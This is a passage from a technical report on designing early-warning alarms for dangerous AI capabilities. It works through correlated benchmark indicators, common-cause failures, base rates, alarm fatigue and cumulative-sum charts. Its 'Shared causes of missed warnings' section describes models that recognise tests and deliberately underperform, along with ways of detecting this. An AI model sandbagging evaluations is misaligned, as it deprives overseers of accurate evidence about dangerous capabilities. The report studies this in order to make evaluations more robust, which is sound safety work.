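With a β of 5%, adding copies cannot bring the failure probability below 0.0005, a twentieth of a single device's. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), in *Solutions for problems in Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, work through a similar case with a β of 10%. Going from a two-out-of-three group (2oo3) to a two-out-of-four group (2oo4) would cut failures by a factor of 46 if all faults were independent. With shared faults included, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.35.

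Engineers have tended to assume a small β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and estimated β at 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had given 5% to 7%. The rates varied widely between installations, and some installations had no shared failures in certain kinds of equipment.

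Shared faults also change how often a system trips spuriously. The safety consultancy exida notes that a higher β makes a 1oo2 pair more likely to miss an emergency but less likely to trip spuriously, since two devices that misfire together cause one shutdown instead of two. A higher β has the opposite effects on a 2oo2 pair, making missed emergencies less likely and spurious trips more likely. The 2oo3 arrangement that was calculated to trip spuriously once in 13,000 years would do so about once in 500 years if 5% of mistaken votes were shared.

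The beta-factor model can be too pessimistic because it assumes that a shared fault always disables every device. Rausand and Lundteigen note that a copied calibration error does disable them all immediately, but heat may wear them out at different times, which leaves a chance to repair one before the next fails. AI tests can have both kinds of fault. A broken grading program might spoil every result, while a model's refusals might affect only some of its biology tests.

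### Correlated readings and the three rules

AI scores vary by degrees, so correlation is often more useful than an all-or-nothing fault. A correlation of 0 between two indicators means that a high reading on one says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together. If n indicators each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the mean has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That is the variance of a mean of fewer independent indicators:

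effective number of indicators = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, eight indicators average out noise only as well as 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation | Effective number, 8 indicators | Effective number, 50 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent indicators can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between indicators. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is two, so a developer gains almost nothing by going from eight indicators to fifty.

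In the eight-domain example, a correlation of 0.5 among harmless models changes the false-alarm rates in different directions:

| Rule, with thresholds unchanged | Independent readings | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one, thresholds at 1.645 | 34% | 22% |
| 2-of-8, thresholds at 1.645 | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| 3-of-8, thresholds at 1.645 | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Averaged-score, threshold at 0.58 | 5% | 22% |

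When indicators' errors are correlated, accidental crossings tend to occur in the same models. Fewer harmless models have at least one crossing, which helps the any-one rule, but those that do are more likely to have several, so agreement between indicators is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a danger raises the scores on two virology tests by 3 each. If the tests' errors are independent, two crossings multiply the odds of danger by about 330. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 70.

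A developer who knows about the correlation can reset the threshold for every rule to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The any-one threshold falls from 2.49 to 2.38, which would be the correct threshold for about six independent indicators. The threshold for the average rises from 0.58 to 1.23.

| Rule, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Narrow danger, independent | Narrow danger, correlation of 0.5 | Broad danger, independent | Broad danger, correlation of 0.5 |
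|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 71% | 73% | 43% | 32% |
| 2-of-8 | 26% | 13% | 63% | 35% |
| Averaged-score | 28% | 13% | 88% | 38% |

The averaged score is still the best of the three rules for broad dangers, but it loses most of its lead. A rise of 1 in every domain is hard to tell from the ordinary variation that the domains share. The any-one rule works almost as well on narrow dangers as before, because it doesn't depend on errors cancelling out.

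### How closely AI benchmark scores move together

Correlations between ordinary benchmarks are higher than 0.5. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank models and reports a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If eight indicators were all correlated at 0.73, their effective number would be 1.3.

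Factor analysis and related methods look for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. The largest is usually a general factor, on which a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. Estimates of its size depend on the models and benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a large one and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* give lower figures than Krakauer:

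| Study | Data | Share of variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | individual answers from many benchmarks | almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |

The 75% and 79.4% reported earlier fall within this range. According to Krakauer, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. For eight indicators with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it would explain 56%, so the example above is close to the lowest of these estimates.

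Part of the general factor comes from mixing old, weak models with new, strong ones, as Epoch AI warns. A developer comparing a new model with last year's models should therefore expect lower correlations. Krakauer adds that most language models learn from overlapping text and that companies optimise for well-known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together without a single underlying ability. The general factor reportedly fell to 64% after reasoning models appeared, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because it is based on only four models.

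The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate remainder for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but the remainder for following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Even this structure left some links between questions unexplained, which they attribute partly to quirks of the evaluation that are shared across benchmarks. When they ranked models by the general factor alone, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. An alarm mostly concerns models near the top, where these quirks matter most.

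Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but an alarm would work less well under the second explanation, because a company or an attacker could train a model in virology alone and its other scores would not reveal it. Epoch sees a little evidence for the second explanation in the Claude models' uneven strengths, which match Anthropic's priorities.

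When indicators share a strong general factor, their average tracks broad progress well. A narrow danger shows up in what remains after the general factor is removed, and can be easier to detect there. With eight indicators and a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction of a harmless model's virology reading is 0.875 times the mean of its other seven readings, and the actual reading varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.75. An alarm that fires when any indicator is more than 1.87 above its prediction has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and detects a 3-point rise in one domain about 93% of the time. The any-one rule on the raw readings detects such a rise 73% of the time.

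Relying on this alarm alone would be dangerous. A model with a reading of 4 in every domain has a predicted virology reading of 3.5, so it exceeds the prediction by only 0.5 and the alarm does not go off. Its virology ability is still just as dangerous as it would be if its other readings were low. The developer would need to keep fixed thresholds alongside this alarm, and would need enough harmless models to estimate the correlations.

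### Correlations among dangerous-capability tests

Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge have also correlated strongly with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on multiple-choice, weapons-related questions with a general capability score and found correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. If general ability were the only link between the biology and cybersecurity scores, their correlation would be about 0.75.

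More demanding tests show the same broad rise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on several biology and chemistry tasks. They had also gone from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025, and from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks to over 40%. But indicators that all rise over two years can still give conflicting results for the latest model, and the alarm has to be based on those results.

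Measures of the same danger can differ more than these figures suggest. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, and how useful its answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. These estimates are rough because they come from 12 models, but models with similar knowledge often differed greatly in how well they resisted these attempts.

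In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave rather than what they know. They gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation. Two benchmarks of harmful requests ranked the models almost identically, while a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests ranked them in nearly the opposite order. An average of all eight would count how models handle harmful requests twice and partly cancel it with the score for answering harmless ones.

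Gains can be narrow even within biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. The biosecurity group SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as Epoch's general index. The biology index could dilute a jump on the few hardest tasks.

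### Shared causes of missed warnings

No rule can detect a danger that every indicator misses. If there is a 10% chance that something keeps all the readings low, detection can hardly exceed 90%, however many indicators the developer adds. A smaller chance of shared failure also matters. Suppose a developer runs three copies of a test that each detect a danger 91% of the time, and the alarm requires two of the three to detect it. If the copies miss independently, the alarm misses the danger 2.3% of the time. If a third of each copy's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss together, the alarm misses it 4.1% of the time.

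Weak elicitation is one such cause. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example with better prompts and tools. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do too little of it and so underestimate their models, and that they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell by how much.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a test's set-up can lower a model's score. An OpenAI model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three attempts with a real robot worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person sent it each error message until the program ran. A developer who used the same limited set-up in all eight domains could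 underestimate the model in every one.

Refusals can also lower several indicators at once. Three recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every sample of one ABC-Bench task with possible harmful uses, although they rarely refused the robot task. A zero on the refused task would not have measured ability, so Liu and colleagues corrected the scores for refusals and marked those with high refusal rates as unreliable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found a correlation of 0.91 between how often models refused routine biology tasks and how often they refused tasks with a hidden hazard. This correlation suggests that the wording triggered both kinds of refusal.

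Sometimes a filter blocks a request before the model can answer or refuse it. In tests by Jin and colleagues, filters in front of one model silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. Testers can avoid much of this problem by testing a copy of the model without such filters or refusal training, and by reporting refusals separately from wrong answers.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse than it can. This is potentially the most serious shared cause of failure, because the model may do it on every test. Suppose underperformance lowers every reading by 1. With independent readings and thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the any-one rule's detection of the narrow danger falls from 71% to 31%, and the averaged-score rule's falls from 28% to almost zero. The broad danger raises every reading by 1, so underperformance cancels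 its effect and the readings look the same as they would without the danger.

Rivera and colleagues instructed models to do badly and tested ways to detect it. When a model underperformed only on certain subjects, its answers often didn't fit its overall ability, and a statistical check caught 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 10% of honest ones. Models that underperformed uniformly were harder to detect because they looked like ordinary weaker models. Comparing a model's ability with its own past results caught 84% of those cases, and comparing individual answers caught at least 94%. These rates are probably optimistic. Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to underperform to be harder to catch than models told to, and a new model has no past results unless the developer tested it earlier in training.

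### Shared causes of false alarms

Leaked questions can raise several scores at once if the training data include more than one published test. The effect is greatest for indicators that rely on old, public questions. A developer can check for it by writing new questions of the same difficulty.

Grading errors can spread further, because one AI judge may grade the answers in every domain. Jin and colleagues compared their AI judge with three human experts. The judge ranked answers in a broadly similar order, but its scores out of 100 were 18.4 points higher for how harmful the answers were and 23.8 points higher for how well models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. Its higher scores therefore made models look more dangerous on the first measure and safer on the second. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated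 Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that they needed a more rigorous study of their automated grader before they could say how well it worked.

Averaging limits the damage from one faulty test, but makes a fault in all of them worse. Suppose a new judge adds half a standard deviation to every reading in the eight-domain example:

| Rule | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate with the generous judge |
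|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 5% | 17% |
| 2-of-8 | 5% | 24% |
| Averaged-score | 5% | 41% |

Averaging the readings reduces the noise that could hide the judge's error, but not the error itself. The developer can fix this by having the new judge regrade the harmless models too. If it grades them just as generously, the error cancels out of the comparison.

### Why different kinds of test help

More tests of one kind tend to share the same weaknesses. A developer with ten automated biology tests can add ten more and still have one grader, one set-up and one model that knows what a test looks like. Tests by experts and data from real use have weaknesses too, but not all the same ones:

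| Cause of error | Automated tests | Tests led by experts | Data from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Likely | Less likely, since experts can change their approach | Depends on the users' skill |
| Refusals | Likely | Experts can notice and rephrase | Likely, but real users meet them too |
| Recognising a test | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Leaked questions | Likely with public questions | Unlikely with new tasks | Not applicable |
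| Faulty AI grader | Likely | Unlikely if experts grade | Possible if an AI reads the records |

Data from real use arrive only after release. Expert tests are slow and expensive, and experts can disagree. But an automated test that a model has learned to recognise may be wrong every time, so a few results from another source can be worth more than many repeats of the same test.

The format of a test also matters. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a virology test of practical know-how is much more informative than multiple-choice questions about textbook knowledge. Studies with people can reveal things that benchmarks don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, because high benchmark scores had left it unclear whether models helped novices do better than they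 would with the internet alone.

Variety reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, calculated that allowing for differences between the devices in a plant's safety system lowers the effective β by 4% to 28%, leaving most of it. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same software and found that the versions did not fail independently. Two groups of virologists could similarly overlook the same route to a dangerous result.

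The choice of test also affects the plan described earlier, in which a first crossing leads to a second test in the same domain. The plan's false-alarm rate was 2% when the two tests' errors were independent, but it rises to 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as could happen when both tests use the same set-up and judge. Having experts run the second test with new tasks and their own grading should bring the rate closer to 2%.

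## Setting thresholds when the danger is rare

When an alarm fires, the probability that the model is dangerous depends on the base rate (the share of assessments in which the danger is present) as well as the false-alarm rate. If the danger is rare enough, most alarms are false, even when only a small share of harmless models set one off.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one assessment in 100 involves a narrow danger, and the developer uses the any-one rule, which detects 71% of narrow dangers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 assessments, 100 involve the danger, and the alarm fires for 71 of them. It also fires for 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. So 71 of the 566 alarms, about one in eight, are correct.

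Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

probability of danger after an alarm = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| Rule, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms in 10,000 assessments | False alarms | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 71 | 495 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 2-of-8 | 26 | 495 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
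| Averaged-score | 28 | 495 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

Silence from the 2-of-8 or averaged-score alarm is hardly reassuring, since it lowers the probability of a narrow danger only from 1% to 0.8%.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the tests. The any-one alarm would be right 1.4% of the time it fired if one assessment in 1,000 involved a real danger, and 61% of the time if one in ten did.

Raising the thresholds makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but by less than it would if detection stayed the same. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which calls the effect of a low base rate the "base-rate trap", points out that stricter criteria also miss more of the true cases. In the eight-domain example, raising every threshold from 2.49 to 3.30 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.39%, but it also cuts detection from 71% to 38%. Half of the alarms are then correct,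 whereas nearly two in three would be correct if detection had stayed at 71%.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth heeding

An alarm that is wrong seven times in eight can still be worth acting on if a missed warning would be much worse than a wasted response. Let q be the probability of danger after the alarm fires. Let F be the cost of responding to a harmless model, and M the cost of a missed warning, meaning the harm that a response would have prevented minus the cost of that response. Responding has an expected loss of (1 − q)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of qM. The developer should respond when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which is the same as

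q > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An alarm that is right 12.5% of the time is well above this threshold, so the developer should respond to it.

The same rule shows when an alarm is useless. With a base rate of 1%, the any-one alarm is worth acting on only if a missed warning is at least 7 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is more than about 320 times as harmful, the 0.3% probability of danger when the alarm is silent is still too high, so the developer should respond to every model without waiting for an alarm. The 2-of-8 alarm is useful over a narrower range, when a missed warning is between 19 and about 127 times as harmful as a false alarm.

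These limits depend on the response, because F is much smaller for another round of testing than for a delayed release. The developer can therefore apply the rule twice. When the any-one alarm fires, the probability of danger is 12.5%, which may not justify holding back a model but probably justifies a week of testing. If the model then crossed a threshold of 1.645 on a second, independent test in the same domain, the probability would rise to about 72%. If it didn't, the probability would fall to about 1.3%, close to its level before the alarm.

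### Choosing k

The cost rule can also settle how many indicators should have to cross their thresholds. With every threshold fixed at 1.645 and a base rate of 1%, 10,000 assessments would produce these errors:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed narrow dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 3,332 | 6 |
| 2-of-8 | 567 | 72 |
| 3-of-8 | 57 | 96 |

Compared with 2-of-8, the any-one rule causes 2,765 more false alarms and prevents about 66 missed warnings, or one for every 42 extra false alarms. The any-one rule is therefore better if a missed warning is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed warning is between about 21 and 42 times as bad, 2-of-8 is the best of the three rules.

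The break-even point changes almost in inverse proportion to the base rate, and is higher for broad dangers, which the 2-of-8 rule detects fairly well:

| Base rate | Break-even cost ratio, narrow danger | Break-even cost ratio, broad danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 420 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 42 | 109 |
| 5% | 8 | 21 |
| 10% | 4 | 10 |

For AI, nobody knows the base rate or the harm from a missed warning well. Estimating the base rate requires counting past assessments in which the danger was present, and developers have few confirmed cases. The rate also differs between a minor update and a much larger new model, and probably rises as models improve. It may no longer be low for biological weapons, since several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their models would meaningfully help novices. The harm from a missed warning is even less certain, because it depends on whether anyone misuses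 the model and how much damage they do.

Rough limits may still be enough to choose a rule. If a developer is confident that a missed warning would be at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the any-one rule is better than 2-of-8 for narrow dangers at any base rate above about 0.04%. Someone who prefers 2-of-8 would have to argue that the danger is rarer, that false alarms are worse than this ratio assumes, or that the danger is broad.

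A developer who can move the thresholds has a better option than changing k. At the break-even ratio of 42, the any-one and 2-of-8 rules both have a total cost equal to about 3,590 false alarms per 10,000 assessments. The any-one rule with thresholds of 2.49 costs only about 1,720. The best thresholds for the any-one rule depend heavily on the cost ratio:

| Cost of a missed warning, in false alarms | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Narrow dangers detected |
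|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.95 | 1.3% | 53% |
| 42 | 2.45 | 5.6% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.12 | 13% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 59% | 98% |

For a narrow danger with a base rate of 1%, a false-alarm rate of 5% is close to ideal if a missed warning is about 42 times as bad as a false alarm, and far too strict if a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad.

### Alarm fatigue

So far we have counted only the wasted response as the harm from a false alarm. A false alarm may also make people slower to act on the next alarm, or lead them to ignore it, which is often called alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

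In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Under the cost rule this is nearly always a mistake, because if one alarm is worth answering, so is every other alarm with the same chance of being true. Answering a random one in eight of the any-one alarms would cut the detection rate from 71% to 9%.

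Slow responses can be sensible, however. In the laboratory study *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people responded more slowly as warnings became less likely to be true, and their strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer. According to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), the shift towards slow responses was clear when 25% of warnings were true, but people still mostly responded quickly when 39% were.

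Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants had no way to check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered. They left far fewer unanswered when they could check an alarm against other data, even when checking took more effort, though a heavier workload weakened this benefit. An AI developer can usually provide such a check by running a second test.

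Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward, called for action. The nurses took longer to reach an intensive-care patient whose monitor had recently produced many needless alarms:

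| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Median response time | Response time estimated by a statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The last row is based on only 27 alarms, and the study couldn't adjust for workload, so nurses with the noisiest monitors may have been the busiest. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30, but the slowest responses were much slower. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a later study in which nurses didn't respond to 67% of monitor alarms on a general children's unit. They often judged that nothing more was necessary, and may well have been right.

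About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, and the evidence on how these false alarms affect people is divided. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but the correlation was very weak, and they called for further research to confirm it.

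Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual share of false warnings didn't predict whether people took protective action. Respondents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, so many may not have noticed the false ones.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and they often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft, which fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people handle unreliable alarms better when they have other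 information.

Much of this evidence comes from people who face many alarms, sometimes dozens in an hour, whereas an AI developer might have a few in a year, so the hospital figures are a poor guide to how strong the effect would be. But in the driving experiment *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, even one false alarm made drivers slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle, and two slowed them no more than one did. Unlike nurses and drivers, AI companies also have a commercial reason to dismiss an alarm that could delay a release.

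Alarm fatigue makes the any-one rule less attractive at loose thresholds. If staff act on every 2-of-8 alarm but only half of the far more numerous any-one alarms, the break-even cost ratio at a 1% base rate rises from 42 to about 58. If they acted on fewer than 30% of the any-one alarms, the any-one rule would catch fewer narrow dangers than 2-of-8.

Stating the probability of danger along with the alarm may help. In an online experiment, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023, *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*) randomly assigned people to receive extreme-weather forecasts of higher or lower accuracy. Those who had seen more false alarms spent less on protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast. An AI alarm that comes with "about a one in eight chance of danger,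 in virology" should therefore hold people's attention better than an alarm with no stated probability.

### Repeated assessments

If each assessment has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a developer who runs twelve assessments a year has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm. Holding that yearly chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of 0.43% per assessment. Under the any-one rule, that means thresholds of about 3.27, at which each assessment detects only 40% of narrow dangers.

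A persistence rule instead requires two alarms in a row. If each assessment still has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of two consecutive false alarms at some point in the year is only 2.6%. But the rule also delays real warnings. An any-one alarm with a 71% chance of detecting a lasting narrow danger at each assessment takes 1.4 assessments on average to fire once and 3.4 to fire twice in a row, a delay of about two months if assessments are monthly.

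Lower thresholds can recover some of this time. Suppose the developer requires two crossings in a row in the same domain, and lowers the thresholds from 2.49 to about 1.36, which restores the 46% yearly chance of a false alarm. The two versions then compare as follows:

| Rule | Narrow danger detected at the first assessment | Detected by the second |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing, thresholds at 2.49 | 71% | 91% |
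| Two crossings in a row, thresholds at 1.36 | almost never | 90% |

For a jump this large, waiting for a second crossing rules out an immediate warning and offers no advantage by the time of the second assessment. It also doesn't help against errors that recur, such as those caused by leaked questions. A persistence rule makes more sense when the danger grows slowly, or when the response is so expensive that the developer wants very few false alarms.

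A cumulative-sum chart is better at detecting small, lasting rises. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for factory inspection. It keeps a running total, S, which each new reading x updates:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − a)

The allowance a is usually half the rise the developer wants to detect, and the alarm fires when S exceeds a limit h. Harmless readings average less than a, so they tend to bring S back to zero, while a lasting rise increases S a little each time. With a = 0.5 and h = 4, readings of 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.5 bring S to 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.1. The alarm fires at the fifth assessment, though no reading has exceeded 1.645.

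Here is how long such a chart takes for one indicator, on average, compared with a single threshold set to give equally frequent false alarms:

| Lasting rise in the reading | Single threshold of 2.75 | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 336 assessments | 336 assessments |
| 1 | 25 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The chart detects a rise of 1 three times as fast, but is slightly slower for a rise of 3. Eight of these charts, one for each domain, would produce a false alarm about every 42 assessments unless the developer raised h. With monthly assessments, the chart still takes more than eight months to detect a small rise, which could be longer than the gap between two generations of models. It would be sensible to run a fixed threshold alongside the chart, so that detecting a sudden jump doesn't depend on the total building up.

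### Accurate alarms that come too late

An alarm can separate dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly and still give no time to act. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They compared several monitors that scored each token (a word or part of a word) as three models wrote, and recorded whether the first alarm came before or after the repetition began.

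One monitor flagged the last token of any response that reached the length limit. On the Apertus model, the area under its ROC curve was 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation. Yet its typical alarm came 3,276 tokens after the repetition started, too late to prevent any of it.

The more useful monitors were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probe for the Mistral model caught 99% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, but its median first alarm came 108 tokens too late. Its counterparts for Apertus and Llama usually fired in time, though this depended on how many false alarms De Negri and colleagues allowed:

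| Model | Median first alarm, 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 38 tokens late | 172 tokens early | 253 tokens early |
| Llama | 250 tokens late | 137 tokens early | 368 tokens early |
| Mistral | 300 tokens late | 108 tokens late | 57 tokens late |

For Apertus and Llama, the probes caught at least 97% of failures at every setting, so the detection rate alone doesn't show that the strictest threshold removed the typical advance warning entirely.

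Persistence didn't help here either. De Negri and colleagues required 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row and lowered the thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the first alarm came no earlier. The Llama probe also gave advance warning less often on two sources of prompts it hadn't trained on. It still caught almost every failure, but the share of its first alarms that came before the repetition fell from 59% to 20%.

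Repetition within a response is a very different problem from a dangerous ability that develops over months, so the numbers don't apply to it. But the trade-off appears elsewhere. Lim and colleagues note that as American forecasters put more emphasis on reducing false tornado alarms after 2012, the detection rate and lead time of warnings both fell. An AI developer who tests an alarm on past models should therefore record whether it fired and how far in advance.

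### Leaving room for growth

An early-warning threshold has to lie below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Otherwise a model could be just under the threshold at one assessment and well past the danger level by the next. Google's alert thresholds and Anthropic's former "yellow line" both allow for this in some form. If ability grows steadily, the threshold should be no higher than

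danger level − growth per month × (months until the next assessment + months needed to respond)

Suppose virology ability becomes dangerous at a reading of 3 and grows by 0.25 a month. The developer tests every four months and needs two months to add safeguards. A model just below the threshold could gain 1 point before the next test and another 0.5 before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold can't be higher than 1.5.

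The threshold needs a further margin for noise in the test. If chance errors have a standard deviation of 1, a model whose true ability is exactly 1.5 will score below 1.5 half the time. To be 90% sure of catching it, the developer must lower the threshold by another 1.28, to 0.22. A harmless model with a true ability of 0 would then set off the alarm 41% of the time.

Better measurement allows early warning with far fewer false alarms. Averaging four independent virology tests halves the noise, which allows a threshold of 0.86 and reduces the false-alarm rate to 4%.

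More frequent assessments also allow a higher threshold, but they help only if the tests are precise enough:

| Assessments | Yearly chance of a false alarm, one test each time | Yearly chance, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every four months | 80% | 12% |
| Every month | 89% | 0.8% |

With one noisy test, the extra opportunities for false alarms outweigh the benefit of the higher threshold. With four tests, monthly assessments nearly eliminate false alarms and leave the same two months to respond, but the developer has to run 48 tests a year instead of 12.

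Some of these alarms will be false only in the sense that the model isn't dangerous yet. An alarm for a model with a true ability of 2 is still useful if a successor would reach 3 before the developer could respond. The base rate for an early warning should therefore also count models whose successors are likely to become dangerous within that time, so it is higher than the base rate for the danger itself.

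The rate of growth is the hardest number to estimate. If virology ability grew by 0.5 a month instead of 0.25, it would gain 3 points in the six months from one assessment until safeguards are completed after the next. The threshold would then have to be zero, the average for harmless models, even before allowing for noise. A new model trained with far more computation could also gain that much at once, so the developer would need to test it during training rather than wait for the next scheduled assessment.

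## Mixed rules and the evidence from hospital early-warning scores

A developer can use different rules for different tests. They can require a set number of positive results among tests of the same danger, use a test that needs few resources to decide which models get a more demanding one, or trigger an alarm on either a high total or one extreme reading. Hospitals have used several such rules on patients' vital signs for years, and researchers have compared them on millions of readings.

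### Voting within each danger

This design, like the nuclear reactors described earlier, uses a separate vote among the tests for each danger, and the alarm fires if any of those votes passes.

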